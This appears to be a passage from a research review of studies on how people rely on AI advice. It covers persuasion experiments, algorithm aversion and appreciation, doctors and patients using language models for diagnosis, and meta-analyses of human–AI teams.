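The result might have been different if the chatbot had tried to persuade people. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot raised the share choosing the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered the share by almost 30 points when it promoted the other. Human advisors with a financial incentive to persuade had a smaller effect.

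This agrees with Jones and colleagues, whose language model also persuaded more people than human advisors did. But Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans, though results varied widely from study to study. All of these results concern what an AI writes, so they can't show what people do when only the stated source of the advice changes.

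### When people have to decide

The case that people avoid AI advice when they have to act on it rests largely on *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, a meta-analysis by Jin, Yang and colleagues in the American Marketing Association's special issue *Generative AI*. They separate decision-makers, who must accept or reject a recommendation, from bystanders, who only evaluate it. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. In an example from the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people are more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommends it, but rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to act.

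This appears to be the opposite of the other evidence. Reis and colleagues found that bystanders rated AI advice lower, and Gallegos and colleagues found that the label hardly changed what people came to believe.

The bystanders may have reacted as they did because Jin and colleagues compared responses to content from AIs and humans, not only to labels on identical text. Better writing by the AI could have offset the effect of its label, as it did for quality ratings in Osborne and Bailey's dating study.

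People may also have to choose whom to consult before they read any advice, when they have little except the source to go on. Osborne and Bailey found that people said they were averse to receiving advice from an AI, although they rated its unlabelled advice above advice from humans. In another of Böhm and colleagues' studies, 1,004 people read two pieces of advice about fake news, one from a human expert and one from ChatGPT, and then chose which to consult on a new problem. Their preference for the AI increased after a good experience with its advice. Reluctance to ask an AI can therefore lead to underreliance even among people who would follow its answer once they saw it.

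But people sometimes favour human involvement after seeing the advice too. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment, customers of a large European savings bank received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker who had the final say. Customers were more likely to follow the advice in their final decisions when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse. Verdickt (2024), in *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, also reports that investors prefer human expertise for stock market predictions.

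The bank's customers preferred a combination of human and AI, but Reis and colleagues found that adding a doctor to the label made no difference. This may be because the banker had the final say, and a person who can overrule the AI reassures people more than one who revises its text.

### What researchers count as following advice

"Decision" and "reliance" mean different things across the studies. The table shows what each study measured and whether it changed only the stated source of the advice or also the actual advisor.

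| Study | What people did | AI compared with | What changed | Reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klingbeil and colleagues | made choices in a game for money | human advisors | label | higher |
| Zhang | revised answers, with prizes | an "expert" | label | no reliable difference |
| Fu and Hanaki | revised estimates, with pay for accuracy | students | advisor | higher |
| Fu and Hanaki, 2025 | revised estimates, with pay for accuracy | linguists | advisor | lower |
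| Gallegos and colleagues | changed their support for a policy | an expert or no label | label | no reliable difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | changed a belief | an "expert" | label | no reliable difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | changed a belief about COVID-19 | a student, journalist or trainee | label | lower |
| Maier and colleagues | divided a possible prize | another participant or no advice | advisor | no reliable difference |
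| *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* | made investment decisions | a banker working with an AI | advisor | lower |
| Böhm and colleagues | stated an intention to follow | no label | label | no reliable difference |

The table shows no trend toward a smaller penalty for AI as decisions become more real. With money at stake, people relied on the AI more in one study, less in another and about the same in a third. Money gives people a reason to set aside a dislike of AI if they think its advice is good, but these results suggest that this is not the main influence.

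A person can also sincerely rate advice lower and still follow it. Suppose people follow advice whenever they think it at least 70 percent likely to be right, and an AI label lowers that estimate by 10 points. Someone whose estimate falls from 90 percent to 80 still follows the advice, but someone whose estimate falls from 75 to 65 rejects it. The label's effect on behaviour therefore depends on how many people start just above the threshold.

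### An AI compared with whom?

Fu and Hanaki's 2025 sessions show that the result depends on which humans ChatGPT is compared with. Participants gave ChatGPT's estimates a weight of 0.505, which was 0.183 more than they gave students' estimates and 0.046 less than they gave linguists'. The same treatment of ChatGPT would therefore have been reported as algorithm appreciation if the study had compared it only with students, and as algorithm aversion if the study had compared it only with linguists.

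Other research that Fu and Hanaki review only partly fits this. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people were more likely to use advice labeled as coming from AI than identical advice labeled as coming from a peer. Larkin and colleagues found that in medicine and finance, people changed their decisions more in response to human experts than to AI. Zheng and colleagues found no general tendency to rely more on AI than on peers when people made numerical estimates.

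The right comparison depends on the practical question. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or a doctor about a symptom needs a comparison with an expert, while someone who would otherwise ask a friend needs one with a peer. A government considering compulsory AI labels needs a comparison with no label, as Gallegos and colleagues point out, because human-written text would normally carry none. As in the ratings experiments, readers without a label made their own guesses: 39 percent thought a human had written the message, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

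### Does personal relevance explain the differences?

Jin and colleagues found that people's preference for human advice weakens when a decision is psychologically distant, meaning that it feels remote from their own lives, for example because it has little personal relevance. This could explain several of the results. Pay for college athletes and the origin of a news article are distant for most people, and AI advice had no clear disadvantage on those topics except when compared with advice from linguists. Vaccines and savings are closer to people's lives, and people responded more on those topics when they believed a human was involved. Ballot and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their result differed from that of Boissin and colleagues, whose participants could choose any conspiracy theory. They add that people may have become warier of language models between the two studies.

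Other studies did not find that people discount AI advice when they have a personal stake in the outcome. In Böhm and colleagues' study, labeling advice as AI-generated did not reliably change people's intention to follow it, even when it concerned their own most important goals. Klingbeil and colleagues' participants had their own money at stake and relied on advice more when they were told it came from an AI.

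Comparing the two conspiracy studies also can't test the idea, because they differ in too many ways. They used different models, sampled different people and described the human differently, and only Ballot and colleagues removed participants who doubted the label from their main analysis. A better test would randomly vary both the label and how closely the topic relates to the participant's life, and keep everyone in the analysis whether or not they believed the label.

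## Why do people with an accurate model at hand often do worse than the model alone?

Some evidence of underreliance doesn't involve labels. In several studies, people who could consult an accurate model scored well below the model alone, so they would have done better to copy its answers. They may have distrusted the model, but people can also fail to benefit from good advice for other reasons.

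### Where good advice gets lost

Using a model's advice can fail at four points. A person may never ask the model. They may ask but leave out a necessary fact. The model may give a poor answer, or mix a good suggestion with several bad ones. The person may also get a good answer and override it.

Of these, only not asking and overriding can normally show undertrust. Someone who forgets to tell a chatbot about a stiff neck might also forget to tell a doctor they trust completely, and someone who gets a bad answer has no good advice to reject. Even not asking and overriding can have other causes. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people never asked for most of the right answers they missed, but some people may have felt sure of their own answer.

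Small losses at each step of using a model can add up to a large gap between its accuracy and that of the people using it. Suppose a model gets 95 percent of cases right when it has the facts it needs. People consult it on 90 percent of cases, give it those facts in 80 percent of the cases they bring, and accept 80 percent of its right answers. If they get every other case wrong, they will be right only 55 percent of the time. If they always consulted the model and never overrode a right answer, they would still be right only 76 percent of the time, so distrust could explain at most about 21 points of the 40-point gap.

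### Members of the public with medical questions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led to their choice. Three groups each chatted with a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

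Given the full scenarios, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition at most 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right level of care at most 44.2 percent of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as people with a model, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

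Everyone with a model had to use it at least once per scenario, so people failing to consult it can't explain the gap. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, compared with 95 percent when they were given the full scenario. That drop accounts for about 26 points of the 60-point gap, and it occurred before people had a good suggestion to accept or reject.

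Some of this loss came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

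Conversation lowered accuracy even when no human took part. Bean and colleagues had another language model play a patient with no medical knowledge, who read the scenario and consulted one of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, much more often than real people did but far less often than the models did when given the full scenario.

The remaining 34 points or so were lost between the conversation and the final answer, though not necessarily because people overrode the models' advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0 percent of those were correct. People listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Someone who trusted the model completely would have had the same trouble working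 out which suggestion to believe.

People weren't penalized for naming a wrong condition, so they could have about doubled their score by copying every condition the model mentioned. Judged by the result, they relied on the model too little, but there is little sign that distrust was the reason. Distrust did lead one user in the 30 conversations to hold back information, to test the model's suggestions. Two others explained their choices by treating the model like a person, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

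Real patients also could not reach the models' 95 percent just by trusting a chatbot more. The models achieved it when given complete descriptions written by doctors, whereas a real patient has to notice the symptoms and decide which ones to mention. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts.

### Physicians with GPT-4 in 2023

Doctors should find it easier to describe a case and judge the answer. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested 50 American physicians on up to six difficult cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

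Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. The estimated benefit was 2 points, with an uncertainty range from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Its estimated advantage over the physicians without it was 16 points, with a range of 2 to 30.

Goh and colleagues had transcripts for 22 of the 25 physicians who were given GPT-4, and all 22 had used it, though some may have skipped it on particular cases or asked it only about details. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they gave it the whole case with a prompt they had refined beforehand. The physicians had to work out for themselves what to type, and 16 of the 25 had never used such a model or used one less than once a month.

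The trial therefore can't separate distrust from lack of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists three possible explanations, none of which the trial tested. Physicians may have written poor prompts, or they may have overridden good advice, either by sticking to their first ideas or by dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas.

The same model did help with a different task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients, with or without GPT-4. Access raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

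### Has the gap narrowed?

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases and scoring system as Goh and colleagues, but changed how physicians used the AI. A researcher showed the 70 participants how to paste the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then pasted in the case with their answers and received a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed.

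*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. Doctors in the AI group gave a first answer to each case and then saw the same fixed set of suggestions, so nobody had to write a prompt. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

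The last column of the table shows how much of the distance between unaided doctors and the model the aided doctors covered.

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
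| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |

The gap narrowed considerably on the cases that Goh and colleagues used. Doctors in both groups closed about half of it or more, whether the AI's own score is taken as the 87 percent in Everett and colleagues' results or the 90 percent in their abstract. A better model is probably not the main reason, since both trials used a version of GPT-4. Pasting in the full case prevents doctors from leaving out facts, so the comparison suggests that much of the earlier gap came from how they used GPT-4. It isn't proof, because the later participants had more experience with AI, and the summary of disagreements may also have made them less likely to override good advice.

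Everett and colleagues instructed their customised AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but judging by the transcripts, those answers seem to have influenced its analysis. So a doctor who tells a model what they already think may get a less useful second opinion.

Doctors using GPT-5 still scored about 20 points lower than GPT-5 alone, and in this trial the only possible cause is that they overrode its suggestions. GPT-5 suggested the right diagnosis for 178 answers that were wrong at first. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong, even though they could list three diagnoses and so could accept a suggestion without giving up their own favourite. Only 1 of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion, though GPT-5 was probably also right in some of those 69 cases.

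This is the clearest evidence of underreliance in the physician trials, but it is less clear that distrust caused it. Doctors who told Bentegeac and colleagues that they had more confidence in AI did not benefit reliably more from the suggestions, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference. The doctors may instead have failed to recognise the right diagnosis when they saw it, since most of them got these cases wrong on their own.

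Other recent trials also found that models help doctors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which tested 60 physicians who had taken a course on using AI, found one of the largest gains. Bentegeac and colleagues cite its results as 71.4 percent with a model and 42.6 percent without. That fits the idea that skill matters, but all the physicians in the trial were trained, so it can't show how much the training contributed. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave a correct diagnosis in 75 percent of consultations with an AI assistant and 65 percent without one. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* found that GPT-4o improved the performance of 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands.

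People with a model can also do better than the model alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model diagnosed cases more accurately than both the model alone and students without one.

The benefits are harder to find among real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* followed 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had help from a language model and 2.0 percent of the others. The difference was not reliable. Failures were so rare that even excellent advice had little room to reduce them.

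In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics changed their prescriptions for more than half of their patients after getting feedback from a language model. They were clearly willing to take its advice, but they followed recommendations that matched an on-site physician's decision only slightly more often than those that didn't, a problem that more trust would not have solved. On average, their diagnoses came no closer to the physicians'.

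### Who is better alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (Hedges' g, the difference divided by the typical spread of scores), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

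Combinations of a person and a model did worst on decisions, meaning tasks with a fixed set of options, where they scored 0.27 below the better of the two working alone. On creative tasks they scored 0.19 above it. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives diagnosing medical cases and forecasting demand as examples of decisions, and summarising social media posts as an example of creation. Only 34 of the results came from creative tasks, so the gain there could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was reliable.

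Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. In over 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depended on how well people judged when to follow it.

A simple formula shows why that is hard when the AI is stronger. If a person follows the AI on a share f of questions, with no ability to tell when it is right, their expected accuracy is

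accuracy together = f × AI's accuracy + (1 − f) × person's own accuracy

Someone who follows the AI on a random share of questions will, on average, score between their own accuracy and the AI's, so a person can beat the AI only by choosing well when to follow it. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent and the two together with 69 percent. Someone who followed the AI on a random 78 percent of the reviews would also have scored about 69 percent. With bird photographs, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent, which is more than following the AI at random could achieve. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

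People who score below a stronger AI would therefore have done better to copy it, but they didn't necessarily dislike it. In the hotel example, people may have followed the AI most of the time and still lost 4 points when they didn't. The pooled research ended only months after ChatGPT appeared, so few of the experiments could have involved a chatbot.

### Giving people a chance to learn

The experiments may also understate how well people would use AI with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

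Combinations of people and AI scored 0.12 above the better of the two working alone in studies with feedback, and 0.17 below it in studies without. Neither figure differed reliably from zero, and the evidence that feedback made a difference was tentative. The gap was wider in studies where the AI also explained its answers, where combinations scored 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from the results whether the AI is reliable.

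None of the 74 papers randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Jones and colleagues did randomly vary it in a separate study, and feedback helped their students resist an advisor that had been wrong.

### Distrust of the AI or too much faith in oneself

People may override a good answer because they underrate the AI or because they overrate themselves. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) separated these two causes in a fact-checking experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans judged whether statements were true after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. They could search the web, earned money for accuracy and saw the right answer after each judgment.

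Participants got 73.5 percent right, almost the same as the 73.3 percent they would have got by copying GPT-4o. They added useful information when GPT-4o was unsure, getting 62 percent right on statements it rated 50–50. But they offset that gain by not following GPT-4o when it was fairly confident.

In the second stage, a new group judged some statements with GPT-4o's estimate and some without it. Comparing the two sets of judgments showed that people gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but put too much faith in what they had found or already believed. In the first stage, 29 percent of the statements that people called definitely false were true.

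These participants had unusually good reason to trust the AI, since the researchers had explained that its probabilities were accurate and tested whether people understood this. Ordinary users know less about their chatbot, so distrust might explain more of their underreliance. Still, the experiment shows that people can rely too little on a model without distrusting it.

Radiologists reading X-rays made a different mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave 227 radiologists predictions from an image-reading AI, not a language model. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own readings. They also treated the predictions and their readings as independent evidence,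 although both came largely from the same image. If both are based on the same faint shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each were based on a different feature.

The remedy depends on which mistake people are making. Evidence that an AI is accurate should help someone who underrates it, but someone who overrates their own judgment may need to see how often they are wrong. Neither will help a patient who doesn't know which symptoms to mention to the AI.

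When people defer readily, they can sometimes beat the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions in teams with two AIs. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. Picking the team's better AI for each question would have given about three quarters, but the teams got 81.7 percent right. Only 7.7 percent of their final answers differed from both AIs' answers, so the people contributed mostly by choosing well between the AIs and occasionally by overruling them.

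## Which tasks draw too much reliance, and which too little?

People followed a chatbot's wrong answers to simple puzzles, but doctors did not use about half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses. Those experiments differ in too many ways to show whether the task affected how much people relied on the advice. Three large reviews have pooled experiments on forecasting, hiring, medicine, shopping and many other subjects to look for an effect of the task. Other researchers have studied the users, especially how confident they feel before they ask.

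### Capability and personal tailoring

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies that compared how a total of 82,078 participants responded to an AI and to a human. They proposed that people favour the AI only when they think both that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't need tailoring to the individual.

When both conditions held, people favoured the AI (Cohen's d = 0.27). If one person rated the AI and another rated the human, the human would get the higher rating about 42 percent of the time. When either condition failed, people favoured the human (d = 0.50), who would then get the higher rating about 64 percent of the time.

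MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives predicting a product's sales and estimating a painting's age as tasks that meet both conditions for favoring AI, because AI does them well and they need little tailoring to the individual. AI diagnoses skin cancer and recommends films at least as well as people do, but people want those results tailored to them. Running an experiment on human participants may need little tailoring, but AI has not been shown to do it well.

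The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* distinguishes between types of failure. The figures below leave out eight outliers, and the last column gives the range that should contain the true effect in 80 percent of similar new studies. Positive numbers mean that people favoured the AI.

| AI seen as more capable? | Tailoring seen as necessary? | Average preference | Range for new studies |
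|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| yes | yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| no | yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| no | no | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Tasks that met neither condition drew no more aversion than tasks that met only one, which fits the idea that missing either condition is enough to put people off. But the ranges are wide enough that a new study could find that people slightly prefer the human, even on a task that meets both.

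Simpler descriptions of the task were worse at predicting when people favour AI. Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate how much each setting involved logical reasoning and how much it involved emotion, and no combination using these ratings identified tasks on which people reliably favoured AI. Where the coders thought AI more capable, people were roughly neutral about it whether or not the task was emotional. These results give little support to the popular view that people trust machines with logic and humans with feelings.

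The capability condition, that people prefer AI where they think it is better, is close to a truism. The tailoring condition is more informative because it predicts that people will turn down an AI they believe is better. But coders, not the participants, rated each setting on both conditions. If the coders shared the participants' prejudices about where machines belong, their ratings would predict preferences without explaining them. Using one rating per setting also hides disagreement. In an example from MIT Sloan, a recruiter may see sorting CVs as impersonal work, while the applicants see it as very personal.

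### A smaller and shrinking aversion

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21. According to the *Descriptive Statistics* published with the review, aversion averaged 0.42 in work from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in work from 2020 onwards. In the later work, people's judgements of competence and performance no longer favoured humans, but their feelings (0.17) and behaviour (0.19) still did.

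Zehnle and colleagues also report that aversion is smaller in more realistic studies. The evidence for this is weaker than for the change over time, because no single feature of realism made a reliable difference. Aversion was 0.14 in studies that measured behaviour and 0.23 in the rest, but it was slightly higher in field studies than in other studies.

Whether AI was compared with experts or non-experts mattered more. People preferred human experts to AI by 0.27 but had no preference between AI and non-experts. Similarly, Fu and Hanaki's students gave ChatGPT's advice more weight than advice from fellow students and slightly less than advice from linguists. Four fifths of the pooled results compared AI with experts, so the average aversion to AI partly reflects researchers' choice of comparison.

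The differences between fields don't fit the tailoring explanation very well. MIT Sloan's examples of tasks that people want tailored fall within medicine and entertainment, where aversion was about average (0.19 and 0.18). Aversion was higher in law and public safety (0.45) and social welfare (0.40), and lowest in business operations (0.12). This is only a rough test, because each field mixes personal and impersonal tasks.

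*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on chatbots, because it analyses them separately from robots and from algorithms that give a result without conversation. Across 261 results from marketing studies, customers responded somewhat worse to chatbots than to human staff (a correlation of −0.12, or a d of roughly −0.25). The gap was larger when customers judged the chatbot itself than when they judged the company using it. There was no reliable gap in what customers did, such as whether they bought something, but only seven results measured this.

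The chatbot penalty was smaller for tasks that require language skill and much smaller in embarrassing situations. Whether a task required social skill made no reliable difference. *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that aversion weakened or reversed in highly embarrassing situations. The computer science students who took their questions to AI to avoid looking incompetent fit this pattern. Embarrassment can lead people to a chatbot even when a human source would be better, so it could produce overreliance.

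The reviews disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was by far strongest towards robots, though this finding rests on only 13 results. Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, and Gelbrich and colleagues found the same for aversion. So people may favour an AI or a human less strongly in their choices than in their opinions.

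All three reviews cover research published by 2023, and the newest articles in Qin and colleagues' list are from 2022. Most of the AIs studied could not hold a conversation as today's chatbots can.

### Preferring an AI and relying on it too much

Like the studies of algorithm aversion and appreciation, these reviews compare an AI with a human, so they don't show whether people trust either one too much. Someone who prefers a model's sales forecast to a colleague's is right if the model forecasts better, and wrong if the colleague knows about a factory closure that the model has no data on.

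Some of the studies that Zehnle and colleagues pooled specified how well the AI performed, which allows a rough test of whether people's preferences follow performance. People rightly preferred the human, by 0.53, where the AI was worse, but they also preferred the human by 0.23 where the two were equally good. Where the AI was better, the preference for the human fell to 0.11, which was not reliably different from zero. People who cared only about performance would have favoured the AI in those cases, so this looks like undertrust. But only 35 results concern a superior AI, and many of the pooled results record feelings, which can be negative even when a person accepts that the machine is accurate.

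If people trust AI according to how capable they think it is, they should trust it too much on tasks that look easy for a computer but that it does badly, and too little on tasks that seem to need a human but that it does well. Looking up a car's cargo space seems like a good job for a computer, and in the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, everyone who received the wrong figure acted on it. Dating advice seems to need a human, and Osborne and Bailey's readers rated ChatGPT's advice above human advice when it was unlabeled but marked it down once they knew its source. Beliefs about what AI can do also go out of date as models improve, so a task can move from one group to the other while people's opinion of AI stays the same.

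### Difficulty and self-confidence

Hard questions justify more reliance on a model only if they are harder for the user than for the model. Suppose the user and the model both usually miss by 10 when estimating some quantity, so the best weight on the model's advice is 0.5. On a harder question, the user's typical error rises to 30. The best weight rises to 0.9 if the model's error stays at 10, but remains 0.5 if the model's error also rises to 30.

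Users can usually tell when a question feels hard to them, but they have little sense of whether it is hard for the model. Someone who defers to the model whenever they feel unsure will rely on it too much for questions that are hard for both, and too little for questions that feel easy but have a catch, such as the bat-and-ball puzzle.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) measured how confidence affects whether people ask for advice and whether they use it. In their first study, 200 American adults planned four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. They could click a button to see a plan written by GPT-4 and use as much of it as they liked. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's.

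People asked for the advice on 81 percent of events. People who were one standard deviation more confident in the AI had about five times the odds of asking, while those one standard deviation more confident in themselves had about 80 percent lower odds.

Confidence was much less related to how closely people followed the advice once they had it. Colombatto and colleagues measured how similar each finished plan was to the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference of one standard deviation in either kind of confidence changed the similarity by only 0.02 or 0.03. Just over half of the plans people wrote after asking for advice were more than 80 percent similar to it.

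The second study, with 300 people, assigned the advice at random. People who received it covered 55.5 percent of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5 percent for those who worked alone. So people who decline such advice because they feel confident probably do worse as a result. However, GPT-4 also scored the plans, which may have favoured those that copied its text.

People who decide whether to ask for advice by how sure they feel will often skip advice they need, because confidence is a poor guide to ability. In the second study, more confident people wrote plans that were only slightly more complete. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, which used difficult questions, even people who felt nearly certain were often wrong.

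Neither of these planning studies varied task difficulty, so they support only part of the argument about difficulty. They show that people who feel less able ask more often, but not whether people ask more on questions where the model has the greatest advantage.

### Ease of checking

Advice that users can easily check should be safer to use. To see whether people checked, Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed an important step from each of GPT-4's plans. They warned participants that such systems make mistakes, suggested checking important information, and offered a $10 bonus for the most complete plan for each event.

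In the first study, people included the missing step in 30 percent of the plans they wrote without the advice and 15 percent of those they wrote with it. They had chosen whether to ask, so those who declined may have been better planners. In the second study, the researchers removed this problem by assigning people at random, and they took three steps out of each plan. People without the advice included 25 percent of the missing steps, and people with it included 18 percent.

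Colombatto and colleagues infer that people who received the advice did not check it thoroughly. Omissions are especially hard to catch because every sentence in the plan may be sound. To notice one, a user has to think through the event independently, which is most of the work the advice was supposed to save. People who received the advice relied on it too much where it had gaps, but they still produced more complete plans overall.

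People often miss even errors that are easy to check, as with the bat-and-ball puzzle and the faulty car-search tool. Being able to check seems to help little when an answer looks complete and people have no reason to doubt it.

These experiments used different tasks and models, and none varied only how easy the answers were to check. They therefore cannot show how much overreliance would fall if the same answer were easier to verify.

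### Facts and matters of taste

Zehnle and colleagues found that people were only slightly more averse to algorithms for subjective tasks than for objective ones, with average aversion of 0.26 and 0.19. The difference could easily be due to chance, since only 69 of the 440 results concerned subjective tasks. Gelbrich and colleagues found a clearer difference among customers, who minded algorithms less when the purpose was practical than when it was pleasure.

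In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, where most advisors were human, people gave advice more weight on subjective or uncertain questions than on questions with one correct answer. This may be because people are less sure of their own view when there is no clear answer.

Too much and too little reliance are also harder to define for subjective questions. If a user enjoys a film a chatbot recommended, the advice was good for them, but nobody knows whether they would have liked their own choice better. Researchers can still compare the results of following advice with those of doing something else, though this is easier for choosing a film than for leaving a job.

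### Personal problems

If people reject AI wherever they want individual treatment, we would expect them to be wary of its advice about their health, career or relationships. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem of their own in one of those areas, while a control group talked about hobbies or interests. The researchers told everyone that they were talking to a language model and should treat its advice with caution.

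Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. A separate breakdown by topic gave lower figures: 73.0 percent for health, 70.5 percent for relationships and 64.8 percent for careers. Only the difference between health and careers was reliable, so there was no sign that people were especially unwilling to take a chatbot's advice about relationships.

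The study doesn't refute Qin and colleagues' account, which is about choosing between an AI and a human. Luettgau and colleagues had no human advisors, and people might have followed a friend or a counsellor even more often. The figure is also self-reported. Someone who already planned to exercise more could truthfully say that they had followed GPT-4o's advice to do so.

In the control group, which chatted about hobbies, 59.5 percent of people also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The 16-point difference is still substantial, but much less striking than the headline figure.

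Following the advice was not clearly a mistake either. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse right afterwards than those who talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups' well-being was about the same. The researchers filtered out harmful messages, and estimated that without the filter only 0.09 percent of the model's messages would have been potentially harmful. Measuring well-being also leaves out some of what people want from advice, such as a better job or a settled argument.

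People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them. In contrast, Landrum and colleagues found that readers rated surprising health advice as less credible. The results may differ because Landrum's readers saw advice that contradicted common beliefs about diet, while a surprising suggestion about someone's own problem may just be one they had not thought of. People were also more likely to follow advice if the model flattered them or tried to validate them, if they were younger, or if they had more experience with chatbots. These correlations do not show what caused people to follow the advice.

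### Does tailoring help?

A chatbot can tailor its advice, so perhaps people resist only AI that treats everyone alike. Luettgau and colleagues tested this by giving the model access to the personal details and questionnaire answers of a randomly chosen group of users. Those users followed the advice 77.7 percent of the time, compared with 73.6 percent for the others. The effect is in the predicted direction but small, perhaps because the other users could still describe their situation in the conversation.

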